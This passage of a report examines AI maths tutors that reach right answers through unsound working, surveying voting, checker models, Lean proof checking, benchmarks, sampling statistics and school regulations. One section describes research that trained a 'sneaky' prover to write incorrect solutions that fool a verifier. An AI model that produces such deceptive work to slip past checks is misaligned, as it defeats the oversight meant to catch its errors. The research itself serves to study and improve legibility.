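Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, because those attempts split their votes among different wrong answers. It doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. A vote among ten attempts will pick the right answer only about 27% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. More repeated mistakes in statistics might explain why it improved less than algebra.

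The figures after the vote count only wrong answers. Pardos and Bhandari's reviewers did check the steps of the single solutions, but every solution they rejected had a wrong answer as well as wrong steps. This is mildly good news about simple equations. However, it means the study has no examples of right answers with unsound working, so it can't show whether voting removes them.

Taking a majority vote among an AI tutor's solutions may not protect students from bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Suppose the tutor simplifies 16/64 ten times. Five solutions divide by a common factor, two strike out the sixes, which also gives 1/4, and three get the wrong answer. A student who sees one at random has a 20% chance of seeing the struck-out sixes. Once the vote discards the three wrong answers, that chance rises to 2 in 7, or 29%. She is still better off overall, because her chance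 of seeing any bad solution falls from 50% to 29%, but the fault she is least likely to notice has become more common.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* tested whether generating many solutions and choosing among them closes the gap between right answers and sound solutions. The models worked on competition problems, and people read the solutions. The models generated up to 256 solutions to a problem, and a scoring model helped to choose among them. Generating more solutions produced more right answers and more sound solutions, but the gap remained. The researchers didn't test newer models that reason at length before answering.

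Developers could find more faulty reasoning by comparing the lines of repeated solutions as well as their answers. If most attempts at the bracket problem contain 5 − 2x + 6 and two contain 5 − 2x − 6, somebody should look at those two, even if every attempt ends with x = 5. Ten solutions cost about ten times as much as one. That is affordable for a fixed set of problems, which a developer can process once before term begins, but much less affordable for every reply in a live conversation.

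### A second model that checks the steps

Another model can read each of the tutor's drafts and send it back if a step looks wrong. Such checkers are least reliable when the final answer is right, which is when a tutor most needs them. In tests by Imran and Bulathwela, even Gemini missed more faults in these cases.

False alarms matter less here than when a tutor is judging a student's reasoning, because the student never sees them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 correct-looking drafts contain a faulty step, and that the checker catches 83% of those and wrongly flags 6% of the sound ones. It will send back about 99 drafts, 57 of them needlessly, and miss 8 or 9 faulty ones. If the rewritten drafts are sound, the share of drafts with a faulty step falls from 5% to under 1%. The check requires a second model and adds a short delay.

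This estimate is optimistic if the checker makes the same mistakes as the tutor, which is likely when both run on the same model. A checker that runs on another company's model is a better choice, although it may still share some of the tutor's mistakes because companies train their models on much of the same text.

The simplest safeguard is to tell the tutor to check its work. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that college teachers had set up by writing instructions on Playlab, a non-profit platform. A model judge found incorrect content in 10.1% of 900 conversations with the intended users. The researchers then wrote a wrapper, a set of extra instructions placed around the teacher's own. Among other things, it told the chatbot to base its claims on available evidence and to check its reasoning and feedback. They randomly assigned 200 American college students to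 use one of ten chatbots with or without the wrapper. Incorrect content appeared in 2.1% of conversations with the wrapper and 10.3% of those without it.

This is a large improvement for so little work, but with 100 conversations in each group, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percentage points. The wrapper also made five other changes, including one that kept replies manageable, and shorter replies leave fewer chances for error. The judge agreed well with human reviewers on a sample of 45 conversations, but that result covers all the kinds of failure in the study, so it doesn't show how well the judge spots a bad step behind a right answer, which other models often miss. Chatbots also gave the answer away too early in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%, which may be a side effect of the wrapper.

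### Formal proof checking

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so it rejects bad steps that a language model can miss because the conclusion is true. But the proof has to be written in Lean's own programming language, which students find hard to learn. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets students write in English, translates each line into Lean code with a language model, and runs the code.

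One of their theorems is that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers from 0 up. Proving it requires *induction*, which means showing that the statement holds for 0 and that if it holds for some number d, it also holds for d + 1. This is roughly how the system would handle a student who leaves out a step.

| The student's line | What Lean checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction on b. | The proof splits into b = 0 and b = d + 1, and the second case may assume a + d = d + a | Accepted |
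| a + 0 and 0 + a are both a, so the first case is done. | The rules for adding zero | Accepted |
| a + (d + 1) is (a + d) + 1, and (d + 1) + a is (d + a) + 1. | The rules for adding the next number | Accepted |
| Both sides are equal, so the proof is finished. | Whether the two expressions are already identical | Error |

The last line is true, but the student hasn't justified it. She needs to use the assumption that a + d = d + a. Without it, she has taken for granted what she set out to prove. Several students in Selden and Selden's interviews accepted an argument with a similar fault.

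To find a hint, LeanTutor removes the faulty line and has the model suggest twelve possible next steps. Lean tests each one, and the system rejects any that rely on the theorem itself or lead back to an earlier position. The search continues until it finds a complete proof or reaches a limit. The model then describes the error and the next step in English.

Lean's verdict is reliable only if the proof is translated faithfully. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, translate proofs into Lean, and gave it a reference proof of each theorem in both English and Lean. It translated 57% of individual steps faithfully, but got every step right in only 18% of the correct proofs. It did better on incorrect proofs, succeeding on 30%, partly because it only had to translate them faithfully as far as the first mistake.

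A bad translation can make a sound step look wrong, because the system treats almost any error from Lean as the student's mistake. Patel and colleagues found in spot checks that this wasn't a big issue. A translation that makes a faulty step look right seems more dangerous. In 51% of the steps the model mistranslated, it had copied a line from the reference proof instead. If the student's step is faulty and the model does this, Lean will check the valid step from the reference proof, and the system will tell the student that hers is right.

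The English feedback can go wrong too. Two graduate students with teaching experience rated feedback on 21 incorrect proofs that the system had translated successfully. LeanTutor's hints averaged 3.7 out of 5 for accuracy, and those from the same model without Lean averaged 3.1. Both scored 3.4 for identifying the error. The researchers didn't test the whole system on proofs it had translated badly, where it might do worse than the model without Lean.

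Current models are much better at writing Lean, so these rates are out of date, but a step that a person accepts at a glance "by symmetry" can still take many lines of code. The prototype also needs a teacher or somebody else to supply a formal reference proof. Lean cannot check an essay on criminal law, and in mathematics it checks only the statement it receives. If a tutor translates the average of two classes as (60 + 80) ÷ 2, Lean will confirm that the result is 70, even if the classes differ in size and the true average is not 70.

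### Training models to write solutions people can check

Model developers could also train their models to write working that makes mistakes easier to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding a model only for right answers can make its solutions to primary-school problems harder to follow. They trained a small "verifier" to predict whether a solution was correct. One "prover" was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover was rewarded for incorrect solutions that fooled it. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the first prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

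Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can reduce its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The paper reports no loss of accuracy but leaves tests with human readers to future work. This method would suit tutors, many of which already generate hidden reasoning before writing an explanation.

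These methods probably help least with right answers reached by unsound working. The sneaky prover is trained to get incorrect solutions accepted, so the verifier gets little training in rejecting a solution that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Unjustified jumps could also survive. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a solution can be coherent from line to line and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. Only companies that train models can use these methods, so a school can do little more than ask whether its supplier has used them.

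### Shorter replies and warnings

Some faulty steps will get through any of these checks, so the tutor's design should also help students notice them. After their study of planted errors, Li and colleagues tested two changes to a chatbot for science and mathematics. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. This is encouraging because a fallacy is more likely than a miscalculation to leave the answer correct. However, the learners didn't consult other sources more often. Shortening a reply can also remove a step that a beginner needs, so a tutor should cut repetition and side remarks before any of the working.

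The other change was to have the chatbot express uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect replies, but the effects on learning were mixed. Some learners seem to have used the chatbot less without putting effort into learning another way. A warning that is the same in every reply also doesn't help learners decide which replies to check. Like the first study, this one was only a quasi-experiment.

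In *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) gave some of 252 school students a general warning that the tutor's on-screen helper might make mistakes. The helper behaved identically for everyone, but the students who read the warning unexpectedly asked it for significantly more hints. Perhaps the warning made them less sure of themselves as well as of the tutor. The study measured hint requests, students' own errors and the time they took, so it doesn't show whether the warning helped anyone catch a mistake by the helper.

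### Making the student use the step

A tutor can ask the student to explain a step or try it on new numbers before she moves on. *Learn Like Feynman* (2025) tested a chatbot that has learners explain what they have studied, and those who used it learned more than those who studied passively. The study had only 14 participants, so this is very weak evidence. A student who explains a bad step may also turn it into a general rule.

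Trying new numbers is safer if someone chooses them well. A student who tests the rule of striking out shared digits on 12/24 removes the 2s, gets 1/4, and can see that it is wrong. If she happens to pick 26/65, she removes the 6s, gets 2/5, which is right, and will trust the rule more. The tutor should therefore take test cases from a prepared list with known answers.

Testing the tutor's rule on similar problems doesn't expose every kind of unsound reasoning. When the tutor makes an unjustified jump, the student has no rule to test. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives the correct positive solution, and so does the same division for x² = 3x, x² = 4x and so on. She will discover the missing condition, that x is not zero, only if she is asked for all the solutions.

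If a test on new numbers matters, developers should have the software present it automatically rather than rely on written instructions to the chatbot. In 53.8% of the conversations with intended users in *EduWild*, chatbots skipped steps that the teacher had asked for. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, their wrapper reduced the rate of such failures only from 43.9% to 32.2%.

### Errors as an exercise, and the basics first

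A teacher can also tell students that an AI solution is faulty and ask them to correct it. Sakibayev, Sakibayeva and Toybazarov tried this in a programming club at a university in Kazakhstan, described in *AI-Generated Errors as a Learning Tool*. In each session, an instructor explained the theory, and the students then had to find and correct deliberate errors in a short piece of code from ChatGPT. The previous year's students had explained and improved code without planted errors. Each year, the club taught 40 students in two groups of 20. The groups that corrected errors averaged 7.8 and 9.3 out of 10, compared with 6.2 and 7.3 the year before.

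The researchers didn't assign students to the groups at random, and only one of the two years' exams asked students to find planted errors. The two halves that had the same lessons also differed by about 1.5 points, nearly as much as the apparent benefit. Many of the errors stopped the program from running, so students could see that something was wrong just by running it. An exercise on unsound working would have to use code that gives the right output for the first few inputs.

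These students already knew some programming and had just heard the theory, which fits Tiffany Li's suggestion of reserving an error-prone chatbot for revision. A student who knows the method can check the tutor's answers against it. But this restriction also takes help away from beginners when a worked example would help them most. A reasonable compromise is to teach a new topic from prepared examples, then let students talk freely with the tutor. None of the studies described here has compared this order with the reverse.

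### Choosing numbers that expose wrong rules

Exercise writers can prevent many cases in which faulty reasoning happens to produce the right answer. Imran and Bulathwela cite the teacher Craig Barton's principle that a student who holds a key misconception shouldn't be able to answer the question correctly. They recommend working out the answer each known wrong rule would give, and changing the numbers if any of those answers is correct.

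| Question that hides the wrong rule | Wrong rule | Question that exposes it | Wrong rule gives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a 4 by 4 square | Add up the sides | Area of a 3 by 5 rectangle | 16 | 15 |
| 2² | Multiply the number by the power | 3² | 6 | 9 |
| 65 − 19 | Borrow from the leftmost digit | 365 − 109 | 166 | 256 |
| Average mark of two equal classes | Add the averages and halve | Classes of 10 and 30, averaging 60 and 80 | 70 | 75 |

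Sometimes one question can't catch every faulty method. Suppose two students ignore the signs and subtract the smaller number from the larger. One then makes the result negative, so she answers −3 to both (−8) − (−5) and (−5) − (−8), which is right only for the first. The other answers 3 to both, which is right only for the second. Either question alone would let one of these students pass, so a teacher needs to set both.

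Choosing a question's numbers so that common wrong rules give wrong answers protects students from the tutor's mistakes as well as their own. If a tutor simply averages two class averages when the classes differ in size, it gets 70, and comparing that with an ordinary answer key reveals a mistake that would otherwise require checking each step. Choosing the numbers takes a few minutes per question from someone who knows the common misconceptions. A developer could also have a program try a list of wrong rules on every question in a bank.

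The method works only for wrong rules that somebody has thought of. It doesn't help with jumps, false remarks that don't affect the calculation, or questions that students type in themselves, which may well come from a worksheet full of equal classes.

### People who check

The strongest human safeguard is to have a human tutor approve every reply, as in the LearnLM trial, where students did at least as well as with human tutors alone. But a tutor must then be available for every message, which removes much of the saving from using AI. A tutor who leaves three in four drafts almost unchanged may also come to trust the model and read less carefully.

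Checking prepared material once takes far less time. In Pardos and Bhandari's study, a reviewer took 38 seconds on average to check each of ChatGPT's solutions. At that speed she could check 1,000 in under eleven hours, a small fraction of the time needed to write them. Her task was easy, though, because every bad solution also had a wrong answer. Looking for an unsound step behind a right answer takes longer, and the reviewer should work through the problem herself first.

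There are too many live conversations for a teacher to read them all, so she has to sample them. If 2% contain unsound working, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of these, and she would need about 150 to be 95% sure. If she recognises only half of the faults she reads, she needs about 300. It also makes sense to add conversations on topics where wrong rules often give right answers, and those in which a student argued with the tutor. A school can use sampling to estimate how often its tutor goes wrong, but it will still miss most of the individual mistakes.

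Teachers will miss some faults too. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), who are developing L2-Bench, a test of AI systems for language learning, warn that feedback in that field can fail in ways that even teachers find hard to detect.

Students' error reports are a poor substitute for these other safeguards. In the statistics chatbot study described by Stevens News, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even when offered a bonus.

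Even if each student is unlikely to report an error, someone probably will when many students read the same solution. If 30 students study one prepared solution and each has a 15% chance of reporting its error, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will. But a mistake in a private conversation has only one reader, so 85% of such mistakes would go unreported. Students would report unsound reasoning less often in both settings when the final answer is correct. If each student had a 2% chance of reporting it, there would be a 55% chance that nobody in a class of 30 did.

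A reporting button also needs a person to respond to reports. In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, the journalist Jill Barshay recalls Khanmigo telling her that her answer to a problem with negative exponents was wrong. She knew it was right and typed it three times before the chatbot agreed. A less confident student might have given up a correct method. Liu and colleagues recommend that educators keep overseeing such chatbots, verify guidance that has serious consequences, and give learners a way to reach a human.

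Even after a school confirms an error and corrects the tutor, students who read the faulty working may still believe it, so the school needs to know who they are. The students in *EduWild* reached their chatbots through anonymous links without accounts, which protected their privacy but would have made it impossible to contact those who had read a mistake. A workable compromise would be to keep records for a limited time and give only a few staff access.

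Research on memory suggests that warnings to students should be specific. General warnings failed in those experiments and specific ones worked, so a notice that the tutor sometimes makes mistakes will probably do very little. A useful warning would name the wrong rule and show a case where it fails, such as two classes of different sizes for the add-and-halve rule. Because corrections can fade within a week, the teacher should also set a similar problem a week or two later, with new numbers and without the tutor.

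## How should a tutor's working be tested, and what do the rules require?

A school won't know how often an AI tutor teaches a false rule until someone reads what it writes, even though the supplier may say that the tutor has expert solutions, a second model that checks drafts and a button for reporting mistakes. Researchers have published several benchmarks (sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) for AI tutors, but most score the teaching and barely test the steps in the tutor's own working.

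### What the benchmarks measure

MRBench comes closer than most benchmarks to testing a tutor's working. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues built it for *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) from 192 mathematics conversations that each end with a student's mistake or confusion. They collected 1,596 possible next replies from seven language models and from human tutors. Four trained annotators judged the replies on eight points, such as whether the tutor found the mistake, gave away the answer or sounded encouraging. Another point is whether the tutor offers "correct and relevant guidance", so a false explanation should lose marks.

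The scores still can't show how often a tutor wrote something false, because wrong guidance and incomplete guidance get the same middle label. The models also had to reply in one sentence, which left little room to show their working.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model gets the right final number on word problems and whether it can find the first faulty step in a student's solution. It does not check the model's own steps. The model's teaching is rated by a small scoring model trained to prefer questions and hints to replies that reveal part of the solution. A hint such as "What is left when you strike out the sixes?" might well score highly, because it reveals nothing and gets the student to act.

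*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark covering six science and mathematics subjects. Experts wrote its 15,220 pass-or-fail criteria, each for a single task. Truthfulness is one of the eight categories of criteria, so some of them test the content of an explanation. But the criteria cover only what the experts thought of, so a reply could meet every criterion for its task and still include a false statement, such as that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

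TutorMoments, the newest of the four, does not score correctness. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues replay real tutoring sessions up to a moment chosen by experienced teachers, then have a model write the next three replies to a simulated student. An AI scorer judges whether the model gave support when the student needed it, set a challenge when she was ready, and left enough of the work to her. With better instructions, GPT-5.5's rate of appropriate challenges rose from 5% to 53%. A school's tutor could improve that much and still make all the same reasoning errors.

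| Benchmark | Check on the tutor's own steps | Who or what scores the replies | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurya and colleagues' MRBench | Correctness of the guidance, judged per reply | Trained annotators | Agreement score of 0.71 between annotators |
| Macina and colleagues' MathTutorBench | None, only final answers | Answer keys and a small scoring model | Scoring model preferred an expert teacher's reply to a novice's 84% of the time |
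| Srinivasa and colleagues' TutorBench | Only where a criterion happens to cover the step | Claude Sonnet 4 | F1 of 0.81 with the majority of three experts |
| Zhang, Ross and colleagues' TutorMoments | None | Claude Opus 4.8 | F1 of 0.93 for support, 0.64 for challenge and 0.70 for doing too much |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases that a scorer finds with the share of its findings that are right. Some of these scores are good, but none measures how well the scorer spots a false step. An AI judge could agree with teachers about hints and tone and still miss a dropped minus sign.

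AI scorers have been least accurate at judging whether a tutor's guidance is correct. When Maurya and colleagues had two language models mark the MRBench replies, most of the models' scores correlated negatively with the human ones, so the models tended to favour replies that people had marked down. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest in which more than 50 teams tried to predict the human labels automatically. On a version of F1 that counts each label equally, the best score was 0.72 for whether the tutor had identified the student's mistake, but only 0.58 for whether its guidance was correct and relevant, the lowest of the four teaching qualities tested. Models have improved since, but a deployer should see evidence that they have improved at this task before letting one replace human markers.

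Other benchmarks could supply parts of a better test. The criteria in *MMTutorBench* (2025) include whether the tutor sets up the next operation properly and carries it out correctly. An AI judge's total scores on this benchmark correlate fairly well with those of human experts (0.725). In *SIT-Eval* (2026), an AI judge scores a conversation turn by turn, though against twelve rules of good teaching. The judge and one of the leading tutors were both Claude models, so the researchers also had a Gemini model score the top two tutors, in case the judge favoured Claude models.

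Benchmark designers may have focused on teaching because they see it as the harder problem. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models excel at tasks with verifiable solutions but struggle to apply teaching principles. This is a good reason to measure teaching, but it doesn't justify leaving the working untested.

### Marking real dialogues

A deployer can measure unsound working directly by having experts mark a sample of what the tutor wrote to students. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) includes a small check of this kind, in which three annotators compared 146 tutor messages containing mathematics with the task, a reference solution and the learner's written work. Each annotator rated about 97% of the messages correct, marked at most two as mathematically incorrect, and couldn't decide about a few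 others. All three rated the same 139 messages correct.

This result is reassuring for that tutor, and it is much more useful to a buyer than a score for scaffolding because it describes what students read. A deployer would also need markers to judge everything the tutor wrote about one problem as a single solution, since a message can be correct on its own and still not follow from the one before. The markers should record separately whether the final answer was right.

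The sample should come from real conversations. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that students and tutors interact differently in real deployments than in benchmarks. Students paste in half a worksheet, change the question or argue, and a tutor that solves a tidy problem soundly may make mistakes in its reasoning when that happens. No such conversations exist before launch, so a school has to begin with a small supervised pilot. Someone should remove names from the transcripts before the markers see them.

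Each solution in the sample needs a label giving its topic, the version of the model that produced it and the instructions the tutor was running on. Two people who know the subject should work through the problem themselves, then independently mark every step as valid, invalid or impossible to judge before discussing and settling their disagreements. The deployer should publish how often the reviewers disagreed before that discussion, because careful reviewers can differ a lot, as they did in Gupta and colleagues' algebra study.

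The results need at least two numbers, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a school compares two tutors on 400 solutions each.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 380 (95%) | 388 (97%) |
| Right answers with unsound working | 19 | 39 |
| Share of right answers with unsound working | 5% | 10% |
| Right answers with sound working | 361 | 349 |

Tutor B would score higher on any test that used an answer key, but it also gives students twice as many solutions that look right and teach something false.

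### How many solutions to mark

If the markers read 300 solutions and find nothing wrong, the tutor's true rate of unsound working could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 sound solutions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of solutions.

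A student who works through about three problems with the tutor each school day sees roughly 600 solutions a year. If 1% of solutions contain unsound working, she will see about six of them, and her chance of seeing none is about 0.2%. To lower the upper limit on that rate to 0.1%, the markers would need 3,000 clean solutions. If two markers each spend five minutes on every solution, 300 solutions take 50 hours in total and 3,000 take 500. That much marking is feasible for a large supplier but not for a single school.

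Finding a few faults raises the limit.

| Unsound solutions found in 300 | Rate in the sample | Highest rate the sample allows (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

These limits assume the markers catch every fault, and research on judging proofs suggests they won't. A deployer can measure how many they miss by mixing in solutions with known faults. If the markers find 28 of 40 planted faults, they catch about 70%, so when they find no faults in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the true rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

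The limits also hold only if the solutions are independent. Ten solutions from one conversation are not, because the tutor may repeat its mistake in all of them. If a deployer marks ten solutions from each of 30 conversations, and faults within a conversation are even mildly correlated (0.2), the 300 solutions carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 3%. Taking one solution from each of 300 conversations, with as many different students as possible, avoids this without extra marking.

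A low overall fault rate can hide a high rate on one topic. If the 300 solutions cover ten topics equally, each topic gets 30, and finding no faults in 30 solutions is still consistent with a true rate of almost 10%. A deployer that marks extra solutions on topics where wrong rules often give right answers has to correct for the oversampling when it reports the overall rate. Suppose half the sample comes from negative numbers, which make up 10% of what students ask, and the markers find 6 faults among those 150 solutions and none in the rest. The raw rate is 2%, and the rate weighted by what students ask is 0.4%. A teacher starting a unit on negative numbers also needs the rate for that topic, which is 4%.

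### Which mistakes matter most

Markers will find errors ranging from false rules to mislabelled units, and counting them equally would be misleading. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), human judges used a form that requires a tutor's reply to be factually correct but allows minor inaccuracies that don't significantly affect it. In TutorBench, a critical criterion counts five times as much as an ordinary one, and a reply loses five points for breaking certain rules, such as revealing the answer when the task is to give a hint.

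Both approaches are sensible for rating a reply as a whole, but the severity of unsound working should depend on what the student might do next time. A false general rule is the most serious, because it can lead to errors in every later problem of that type. Leaving out a condition, as in dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero, is nearly as serious. A copying slip that changes nothing else may confuse the student only briefly, although a dropped sign could matter more if the student mistakes it for a method.

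Adding weighted faults into one score brings back the problem that step-level marking was supposed to solve. If a false rule counts for 5 and a copying slip for 1, a tutor that made ten copying slips gets the same penalty as one that taught two false rules. Parents and teachers would care a lot about the difference, so a deployer should report the count for each kind of fault next to any total. Publishing a few examples of each would also help, since schools may disagree with the markers about which faults are minor.

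### After an update

A test result applies only to the version of the tutor that was tested. The supplier may switch to a cheaper model or change the hidden instructions, and the school may not notice because different models' fluent explanations look much the same. *CSTutorBench* (2026) compared 11 fairly small models as tutors for VEX, a block-based programming system for school robots. Every model scored at least 94% for vocabulary, but their accuracy about what the blocks and sensors do ranged from 41% to 94%. Size was a poor guide to overall quality. One model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 77%, while another with 30 billion scored 52%. The benchmark has only 17 questions, so the exact scores matter less than the size of the gaps.

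Marking another 300 solutions after each update would often miss a serious decline. If the rate of unsound working tripled from 1% to 3%, a deployer would need about 770 solutions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A fixed set of difficult problems is more sensitive. The deployer might choose 200 questions that a known wrong rule happens to answer correctly, then collect several replies to each from the old and new versions. This quickly shows whether the new version is worse, though it doesn't estimate how often students meet a fault, because the questions are harder than usual. The deployer should keep some of the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

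### Testing the students as well

Markers may miss a faulty step, and students may ignore one that the markers find. A test that students take without the tutor shows what they learned. It should come after a delay and include problems on which the likely wrong rules fail, as in the proposed two-class experiment, and add some unfamiliar situations. If 12 students in a year group of 200 answer 70 to the problem with unequal classes, they have probably learned to add the averages and halve the sum.

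Those 12 students may have learned the rule somewhere else. Classes that didn't use the tutor give a baseline, and the conversation records show whether the students saw the rule in the tutor's working. A school that finds it in the records can correct it the same week.

### England's standards

England has some of the most detailed official expectations for AI in schools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, mainly for developers and suppliers. The department published the first standards in January 2025 and added others, including some on cognitive development, a year later. The standards also cover harmful content, security, privacy, emotional dependence, mental health and manipulation, but none requires a tutor's explanations to be correct.

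Several rules come close to covering a tutor's working. A product "should consistently perform as intended", and suppliers should test new versions before release. But the testing is for "safety compliance", and a supplier whose tutor reaches the right answers could argue that it performs as intended. Products also shouldn't mislead users or show "unjustified confidence", but that standard appears in a section on manipulation, alongside flattery and threats, so it seems to be about persuasion rather than a sincere-sounding mistake in algebra.

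The standards on cognitive development would change a tutor's working most. By default, products shouldn't give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should begin with hints or partial steps, ask the student for an attempt, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. This guards against the copying that probably caused most of the harm in the Turkish trial, but it doesn't make the hints valid. A tutor could still offer a wrong partial step, such as "Start by borrowing from the leftmost digit", and a pupil who is stuck may build it into her method. There is also evidence that beginners learn well from worked examples, which the default restricts, although the department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material.

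A school can still use the standards to ask about a tutor's working. Suppliers should state what their product is for and provide enough evidence that it does that. If a supplier advertises a tutor that explains mathematical methods, a school can reasonably ask for evidence about the explanations. Products should also record students' prompts and the replies, which are what the markers need. But the regular reports to teachers cover how much thinking students hand over to the tutor, how personally they engage with it and how long they spend using it, not the tutor's mistakes.

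The department could close much of the gap without writing a new standard. It is working with Oxford's education department on an online resource that illustrates the existing standards, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites imagined scenarios and product concepts. Under "perform as intended", the resource could include an example of a tutor that gets 1/4 from 16/64 by striking out the sixes, labelled as a failure.

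### Public programmes and trials

The British government is paying for new AI tutors. According to its April 2026 press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, up to eight organisations would receive £300,000 each to develop tools in English, mathematics, science and modern languages for pupils in Years 9 and 10, who are mostly 13 to 15 years old. Testing in schools was to start in summer 2026 under teacher supervision, and successful tools could become available nationally from 2027, supporting up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. To take part, suppliers must ensure that every tool meets the product safety standards.

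The programme also includes new national benchmarks to check that AI tools are "accurate, age appropriate and safe". The government's Incubator for AI is developing them with hundreds of teachers, who write example classroom interactions and scoring criteria. One aim is to assess new models quickly as they appear. These benchmarks could fill the gap in the standards if "accurate" covers the tutor's working as well as its answers. Criteria that check only the final answer would let unsound working pass, as an answer key does. Teachers who know the common misconceptions are well placed to write interactions in which a wrong rule gives the right answer.

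Better evidence about learning should be available next year. On 27 November 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds research in English schools, announced three randomised trials for spring and summer 2027.

| Who runs it | What it compares | How it measures learning | Schools, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Google Gemini's guided learning mode with usual support for Year 9 mathematics homework, over six weeks | Assessment in class | 51 |
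| Behavioural Insights Team | Guided AI, standard AI and no AI for Year 10 science revision | Unaided assessment one to two weeks later | 63 |
| University of Leeds and partners | Year 9 biology with and without AI tools | Tests of learning, and of retention about three weeks later | 20 |

The delayed tests are a strength. The trials mainly examine whether pupils hand their thinking over to AI, and they measure what pupils learn, not whether the tools' explanations are valid. The researchers could get some evidence on validity with little extra work by saving the conversations, having experts mark a sample, and including a few test questions on which common wrong rules fail. With that many schools, they would be able to detect even a small number of pupils giving the wrong answer that one of those rules produces.

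### Europe, the United States and UNESCO

The European Union's AI Act lists four high-risk uses of AI in education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and monitoring students for cheating in tests. A tutor that only explains topics and answers questions isn't on the list. But evaluating learning outcomes explicitly includes cases where the results are used to steer a student's learning, so a tutor that marks a student's work and then decides what they study next may well count. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt unless they profile people.

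Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider has to state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify that accuracy includes the reasons given for an answer, so a provider could presumably report how often its tutor marks work correctly and leave out how often its explanations are sound. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these, so deployers will need to check which date is in force. For an ordinary tutoring chatbot, the main duty is to tell students that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

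American guidance is more permissive. In July 2025 the US Department of Education told schools and other grant recipients that they may spend federal grants on AI, including for tutoring, as long as they follow existing law. It favoured tools that support teachers and protect students' data, but set no test for whether explanations are correct. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI in education recommends a minimum age of 13 for using such tools in class, and recommends that institutions check whether a tool is ethically and educationally suitable. That would include checking the tool's working, but the guidance leaves each institution to decide how.

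### How strict should a threshold be?

Since no rule sets a maximum rate of unsound working, a school or government would have to choose one. One reason to set a strict limit is scale. If 450,000 pupils each saw 600 solutions a year, a rate of 1% would produce 2.7 million solutions with unsound working. Many might repeat the same few false rules, because the pupils would all be using a handful of models. Pupils would also struggle to protect themselves, since they tend to trust a right answer and lack the knowledge to question the steps. Competition between suppliers will not fix the problem on its own, because a buyer can see a tutor's manner and right answers in a ten-minute demonstration, but not a fault in one solution out of a hundred.

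A strict limit could also keep out good tutors. Suppose a government requires 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%, and tests each tutor on 300 solutions. A tutor passes only if none of them has a fault. One with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have a 22% chance of passing. With 3,000 solutions and up to 20 faults allowed, its chance would rise to about 92%, but marking would take 500 hours for each version. Large companies could pay for that more easily than small ones, and a tutor for a minority language or a specialist course might never reach the market. Some students without an approved tutor will instead use a general chatbot that gives full answers and that nobody checks.

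Schools also don't ask this of anyone else. They use textbooks that contain mistakes, and nobody marks 300 of a new teacher's explanations before she meets a class. In MRBench, replies by expert human tutors got full marks for correct and relevant guidance 67% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4. The human tutors in TutorMoments scored no better than models with minimal instructions. Neither result shows that people teach false rules more often than machines do, because MRBench also took marks off for incomplete guidance, and the teachers who chose the moments for TutorMoments were told to look for ineffective tutoring. But it would be odd to reject an AI tutor for its fault rate when nobody has measured the same rate in the person it would assist.

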